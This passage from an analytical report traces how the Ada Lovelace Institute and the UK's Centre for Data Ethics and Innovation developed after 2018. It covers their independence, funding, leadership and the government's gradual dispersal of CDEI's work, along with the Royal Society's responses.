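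Nuffield was probably right not to reserve board seats for the partners. Giving each of the eight a seat would have filled the board with institutional interests, including those of a technology trade association. But without a reserved seat, the Royal Society had no formal way to hold the institute to the ideas in the 2017 report.

### Dividing the work with CDEI

A week after the Budget, Leyser offered a reason for the country to have both planned bodies. The Convention could take "a long-term view on fundamental issues", while CDEI would deal with more immediate problems linked to the work of government and advise on legislation and regulation.

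The academies kept to this division of work in their 2018 consultation response. They expected CDEI to examine challenges and opportunities "already known or anticipated", and the institute to look further ahead, to the direct and systemic consequences of data science. The institute agreed, telling DCMS that "readily identifiable" issues should mainly concern government, regulators and practitioners, while it would prioritise long-term research, public deliberation and good practice.

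This neat division is difficult to apply. DCMS had given CDEI the job of anticipating problems, and in the same response the academies supported its plan to look at "longer term issues emerging on the horizon", calling this core to effective stewardship. The institute's founders also wanted it to address the present. Nuffield had launched it with references to that month's scandals, and by March 2019 Gardam was recommending that debates about AI start from "our current social dilemmas", with facial recognition among his examples. If a police force wants to scan faces in a crowd, for instance, a sensible decision about whether to allow it depends on the long-term question of what constant identification does to public life.

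Independence from government was a better reason for having two bodies. Gardam said regulators and CDEI, "as arms of government", should not try to cover everything. An outside institute could study how the state uses data without first agreeing its programme with a minister. It could also work on questions with no obvious route into policy, which a small government centre with projects to deliver would struggle to justify.

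In its consultation response, submitted before it had a board, the institute supported CDEI's proposed role and suggested only "modest" changes. It answered four of the eight questions and skipped the one about putting CDEI on a statutory footing. It did say that CDEI should report to Parliament, ideally with a link to the most relevant select committee. It also warned that citizens' juries would not suit every question CDEI might want to put to the public. The advice was polite and fairly cautious, and the institute expected to work closely with CDEI.

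### How the institute compared with the academies' steward

Nuffield had not set out to build the steward that the academies had proposed, so the institute cannot be blamed for not being one. Comparing it with the six characteristics is still useful, because it was strong in several areas where CDEI was weak.

The arrangement gave the institute independence from government and industry. No minister could veto its work programme, and its £5 million came from an endowment that Lord Nuffield had created in 1943, not from technology companies. The Royal Society's lack of formal control also helped, because the trade association techUK apparently had no more control than it did. The academies had wanted the institute to be independent of academia too, but its first board was drawn heavily from universities and learned societies. The Nuffield Foundation promised to appoint people from other sectors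 in 2019.

The institute could easily find expertise through these partners, but it was less certain to connect with diverse communities. Gardam wanted an "uncompromisingly international perspective", and the institute aimed from the start to bring different voices together. In December 2017, however, he had named public engagement as a critical area where Nuffield still had to work out its approach.

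The institute was somewhat more secure than CDEI, because a change of minister could not end it. It had five years of funding and had used only £349,000 by the end of 2018. It had no guarantee of funding after the five years, and Nuffield gave the board the task of helping to secure its "long-term sustainability". Nuffield's trustees could also decide that the money would do more good elsewhere, but a charity has less reason than a government to close an institute for producing awkward findings.

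The one characteristic the institute could not build into its design was a close link to decisions. The government had promised to reply to CDEI, but nobody had to answer the institute or even read what it published. The academies had allowed for informal influence. In 2017 the Health Secretary called a Council on Bioethics briefing an "invaluable resource", which is evidence that a body without powers can acquire such influence. But the Council had by then worked for a quarter of a century in a field where regulators such as the HFEA could act on good advice. The institute was new, and the people whose decisions it hoped to change were spread across thousands of companies and public bodies. It proposed sharing its insights with CDEI as one route to influence, but this would have made its influence on government depend partly on a centre that ministers controlled.

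## The Royal Society and the two bodies after 2018

Since 2018 the Royal Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute have cooperated occasionally, but there is no sign of a formal partnership. They ran a workshop with several other organisations, and the institute's director wrote an article for the Society's website. Their strongest link is Julie Maxton, the Society's executive director, who became chair of the institute's board in October 2023. The Society had even less to do with CDEI, which lost its independence in stages before the government broke it up in January 2025.

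### Occasional cooperation with the institute

The workshop, on 12 March 2020, was about how charities and volunteers can use data. The Society's partners were the institute, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the Open Data Institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and DataKind UK, which gives charities free help with data science. They organised the discussion around the four practical principles from the 2017 report, so the Society was still trying to put them into use.

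One speaker, Muki Haklay, showed how hard this can be. In 1997 Friends of the Earth put records of factory emissions online, searchable by postcode, but few people had an internet connection fast enough to use the site. Air-quality data later became much easier to get, but local groups complained that it was not in "community language". Publishing such figures makes decisions about a factory more transparent but does little to include the people who live nearby.

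In mid-2020 the Society published an explainer on who governs data in the UK, with two accompanying articles. In the Royal Society's *Getting data right* (2020), the institute's director, Carly Kind, recalled the academies' call for a stewardship body and wrote that the institute "was created in response to this call". Nuffield had claimed less in 2017 and 2018, when it gave several sources for the idea and expected CDEI to be the steward. Kind was also writing as the Society's guest. Her summary of the call mentioned deep connections to diverse communities but left out closeness to decisions, the quality the institute most obviously lacked. Her claim is fair if it means only that the 2017 report was one reason the institute was created.

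CDEI's chair, Roger Taylor, wrote the other article, the Royal Society's *Using data for the public good* (2020). He said more cautiously that the 2017 report had "helped set the wheels in motion" for CDEI. He described CDEI's new AI Barometer, which drew on more than 120 experts to map the most pressing risks and opportunities of AI and data use in different sectors. The Barometer was probably the closest CDEI came to the academies' idea of a steward that watches the whole system.

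Taylor worried that uncertainty about law and ethics was stopping organisations from sharing data that could do good. Kind was more concerned with who was missing from the data and from decisions about its use. She cited a study of COVID-19 deaths that analysed 17 million patient records, 26% of which lacked the patient's ethnicity.

The institute carried out other joint projects without the Society. In autumn 2020 it held events on the government's National Data Strategy with the Royal Statistical Society and three other organisations, which the Open Data Institute's *Getting data right* (2020) lists. In March 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Council jointly published the report on legal mechanisms for data stewardship. Its working group compared three ways of looking after data:

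- data trusts, whose trustees exercise people's data rights for them and have a legal duty to act in their interests;
- data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and manage it together;
- contracts and corporate structures through which organisations share data on agreed terms.

The City of London Law Society, the Open Data Institute and the Data Trusts Initiative endorsed the report. The Royal Society neither published nor endorsed it, which is not very surprising, because the report was not about the academies' kind of stewardship. Still, this suggests that being a founding partner did not commit the Society to the institute's later work.

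The institute and its funder still mention the Society mainly as part of their history. On its current page about the institute, *Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada)*, the Nuffield Foundation says it established the institute "in partnership with" the Society and the other founding organisations, but describes no continuing role for them.

### The institute's chairs

Alan Wilson retired as executive chair in February 2020, and his deputy, Hetan Shah, stood in. According to the University of Southampton's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall appointed Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* (2020), Nuffield then appointed Wendy Hall as chair for three years from 1 June after open recruitment. Hall, a computer scientist, had proposed data trusts in her 2017 review for the government, and she also chaired the working group on legal mechanisms.

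Maxton, who had given the Society's endorsement when Nuffield announced the institute in 2018, succeeded her in October 2023, also for three years. The Nuffield Foundation's *Dame Julie Maxton appointed as Chair of the Ada Lovelace Institute* describes her career as a lawyer, academic and administrator, including a past seat on the Turing Institute's board, but does not present her as the Society's nominee. The Royal Society's *Julie Maxton*, her staff profile, lists the post next to her chairmanship of the Kalisher Trust, a legal charity.

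Maxton's appointment gave someone from the Society more influence over the institute than the Society had ever had as a founding partner. The board leads the institute's strategic development and is responsible for its long-term sustainability, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *Professor Shannon Vallor appointed to Oversight Board of the Ada Lovelace Institute*. But Nuffield chose Maxton, and the Society could not have replaced her. Her term was due to end in October 2026, and neither organisation appears to have announced a renewal or a successor.

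Other people link the institute to the academies. *Why AI will fail without the humanities and social sciences* (Shah, 2026) describes Shah as now chief executive of the British Academy, so the heads of staff of both academies have chaired the institute at some point. Francine Bennett, a board member since 2019 and former interim director, has spoken to and advised the Royal Society, according to the British Library's *Francine Bennett*.

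These links probably make it easier for the organisations to talk to each other. They also show how small this circle is, one of the Democratic Society's worries in 2017. The institute has partly addressed this by consulting members of the public directly, for example through its Citizens' Biometrics Council on technologies such as facial recognition.

### The institute's funding and standing

Nuffield's original commitment averaged £1 million a year. In 2025 the foundation spent £2.9 million on the institute, about 9% of its charitable expenditure, according to its *2025 Annual report and financial statements* (2026). The institute has also raised money elsewhere, including a MacArthur Foundation grant of $500,000 over two years from 2023 (MacArthur Foundation, *Nuffield Foundation*).

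Nuffield could have stopped funding the institute when the first five years ended, but it spent more, which is good evidence of the institute's durability. The institute's objectives for 2025 to 2028 include studying how AI affects people, with a focus on the public sector, and examining what incentives companies and others have to manage AI's risks. The institute has also survived several changes of leadership. Gaia Marcus, who had worked on data strategy in government and charities, became director in June 2024.

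The institute remains one of Nuffield's hosted centres and depends heavily on its funding. If Nuffield withdrew, the Council on Bioethics would still have its two other funders, but the institute would have to replace most of its income. Nuffield adopted a new strategy in 2025 under a new chief executive, with AI among its priorities, but a later strategy might not favour the institute in the same way.

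The institute is clearly independent of ministers. At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, it called for international cooperation on governing AI when, by Nuffield's account, there were moves towards deregulation. Its independence from industry is slightly less clear. Nuffield has appointed Shakir Mohamed, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Ali Shah, who leads work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture, to the institute's board. They bring knowledge the institute needs, and two seats do not give their employers control. But Google DeepMind builds the kind of systems the institute studies, and the academies had wanted a steward independent of industry.

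The Nuffield Foundation's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) calls its three centres "highly respected institutions in their own right". Nuffield is hardly a neutral judge, so the Ada Lovelace Institute's recent work is better evidence. In 2025 the institute published two briefings based on six years of research into how the public sector uses AI. One of them, *Learn fast and build things*, distilled more than 30 earlier reports. Officials and committees then invited the institute to present its findings. In November the institute, Nuffield and the Council on Bioethics brought together regulators (including the ICO and the HFEA), government officials and companies such as Apple to discuss how to govern new technologies.

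Government officials listen to the institute, and it has some ability to bring people together, as the academies wanted a steward to do. It is harder to tell how often the institute changes a decision, since an invitation to speak shows only that officials are interested.

### CDEI becomes part of the department

On 10 September 2021 the government dropped its plan to put CDEI on a statutory footing. John Whittingdale, the minister for data, said in a written statement that CDEI's status as an expert committee was "adequate" and that there were no plans for legislation "at this time". CDEI would no longer have to report to Parliament separately from DCMS, and Parliament would scrutinise it like any other part of the department's work.

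The same statement changed CDEI's primary role to "operationalising government's data and AI policy", in line with the government's priorities at the time. This was a bigger change than the loss of a promised Act. A team whose main task is to carry out a policy can point out practical problems, but it is in a worse position than an adviser to tell ministers that they shouldn't pursue the policy at all.

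Whittingdale also announced a new advisory board, which kept some members of the old one. The new board helped CDEI with work such as the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for public bodies to explain the algorithmic tools they use to make decisions about people. In early 2023 CDEI moved fully into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

The advisory board closed on 9 September 2023 without a public announcement. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported the closure later that month. The interim chair, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge University, said he had had "strong suspicions" but that nobody had discussed the closure with him beforehand. Another member, speaking anonymously, had assumed the board would continue, but around August officials told members at short notice that it would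 close. In future, officials would contact individual experts from a pool when they wanted advice on a project.

Ministers described the closure as routine. When the Bishop of Oxford, who had sat on CDEI's first board, asked about it in the Lords, Viscount Camrose replied that members had served fixed terms ending that September, and that CDEI would now use a broader range of expertise from across DSIT (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023).

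These accounts are compatible. "Sacks" in the headline is too strong because the members' terms had run out, but the government still chose not to reappoint or replace anyone. In the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI)'s *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), the departing members were mostly warm about the centre. One of them, Marion Oswald, wrote that governments needed "critical friends" and hoped CDEI would keep its distinct identity "despite the disbanding of the Advisory Board".

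A pool of experts may well bring more varied knowledge than a board of eight, but officials decide whom to ask, when and about what. The board's members were chosen through the standard public appointments process, and the anonymous member told The Record that they kept minutes and worked openly. They could also raise subjects the department had not asked about, which experts in a pool cannot easily do.

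An anonymous former senior official at CDEI told The Record that the government had lost interest in the body. Its staff had at first assumed it would get a statutory footing or a place outside the department. By the time it was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, its purpose had become much less clear to the government, and ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". This account fits the sequence of events better than a plan to silence CDEI would. A statutory footing would have given CDEI some protection against the loss of interest.

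### From a new name to dispersal

On 6 February 2024 the government renamed CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The government's news story, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), said the new name reflected the unit's mission more accurately and highlighted its work on tools for adopting AI responsibly. This description was true, but the mission had moved away from independent advice well before the renaming. In October 2025 Ian Murray, a minister, said the remit had not changed with the name but CDEI's functions had evolved since 2018, according to Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

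The unit lasted less than a year. On 22 January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that three other parts of DSIT would take over its staff and work, to put specialists close to the teams bringing in AI and digital technology. The unit also said the Government Digital Service, which runs shared digital services for government, would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The panel would offer some outside advice on the public sector's use of AI, but it would belong to the service that promotes this use and be much narrower than the independent steward of 2017.

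Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT the next day. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* quotes the government's statement to Parliament that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and that DSIT's functions would go where they could have the most direct impact. Science and innovation went to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. DCMS, which had set up CDEI in 2018, took back digital policy. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026).

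The announcement did not mention CDEI's former work, but the new homes of the wider functions suggest where most of it went.

| CDEI's former work | From January 2025 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible use of AI and data in the public sector, algorithmic transparency, privacy-enhancing technologies | Government Digital Service | Unclear when the change was announced |
| AI assurance (ways of checking that AI systems work as they should) and the Manchester Prize for AI | AI Opportunities Unit | Probably the Cabinet Office, with AI strategy |
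| Research on public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team | Probably DCMS, with digital inclusion |

The first row contains most of what remained of CDEI's work on ethics in government. On the day of the change, Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported that it raised questions about where the Government Digital Service would go. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology policy across government and that experts were divided about the results. Dispersing responsibility also revives the academies' original worry about problems that fall outside any body's remit.

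### Had the government's needs changed?

The government argues that CDEI's job changed because the country needed something different. Whittingdale said that CDEI's first two years, an internal review and a public consultation had all shown that organisations needed more active help with using data responsibly. Taylor's 2020 article supports him. He wrote that organisations often came to CDEI wanting to use data for public benefit but not knowing what good governance looked like. Another report on principles would have done little for them, but a tested method or standard might have helped.

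Later ministers could add that AI had advanced quickly and that many more departments were using it. When a hospital or council buys an AI system, it makes sense for people who understand bias and transparency to work beside those advising on the purchase. A separate centre can easily end up publishing guidance that nobody reads. There is also a case for not paying for an official adviser when the Ada Lovelace Institute and others outside government already study the same questions.

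All of this justifies a team inside government to help with practical work, but it does not show that the government no longer needed an independent adviser. The government could have kept a small statutory body alongside the team. The transparency standard shows the weakness of relying on the team alone. In 2023, just after the board closed, the anonymous board member told The Record that central government had not adopted the standard extensively and that the government's white paper on AI had not promoted it. An independent CDEI could have made the same criticism in a report to Parliament.

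CDEI did badly on independence and durability, while the institute did fairly well. CDEI was only partly independent in 2018 and had no independent governance by the end of 2023. It lasted a little over six years as a recognisable organisation, including its time under the new name. The institute has kept its name, mission and independence from ministers for more than eight years, though it relies on one funder's continued support. The practical work CDEI started outlived it, and a standard that officials use may matter more to someone refused a benefit than an independent report would. But a team spread across departments cannot be the body the academies wanted, one that people would trust on controversial questions.

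### The Royal Society's response

Responding to the abolition of DSIT in *Changes to government science department*, the Royal Society's president, Paul Nurse, said it was essential that science was "in no way a junior partner" in the new department. He also praised Patrick Vallance, the outgoing science minister. Nurse did not mention data governance or what remained of CDEI's work. The Society's priorities are understandable, since the future of DSIT's research budget, which Huxiu put at £13.9 billion for 2025–26, mattered far more to scientists than which department would house a few teams of officials.

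The Society's apparent silence in 2021 is harder to explain, because the academies had supported a statutory footing for CDEI three years earlier. The Society does not appear to have objected publicly when ministers dropped the plan, or when they closed the advisory board two years later.
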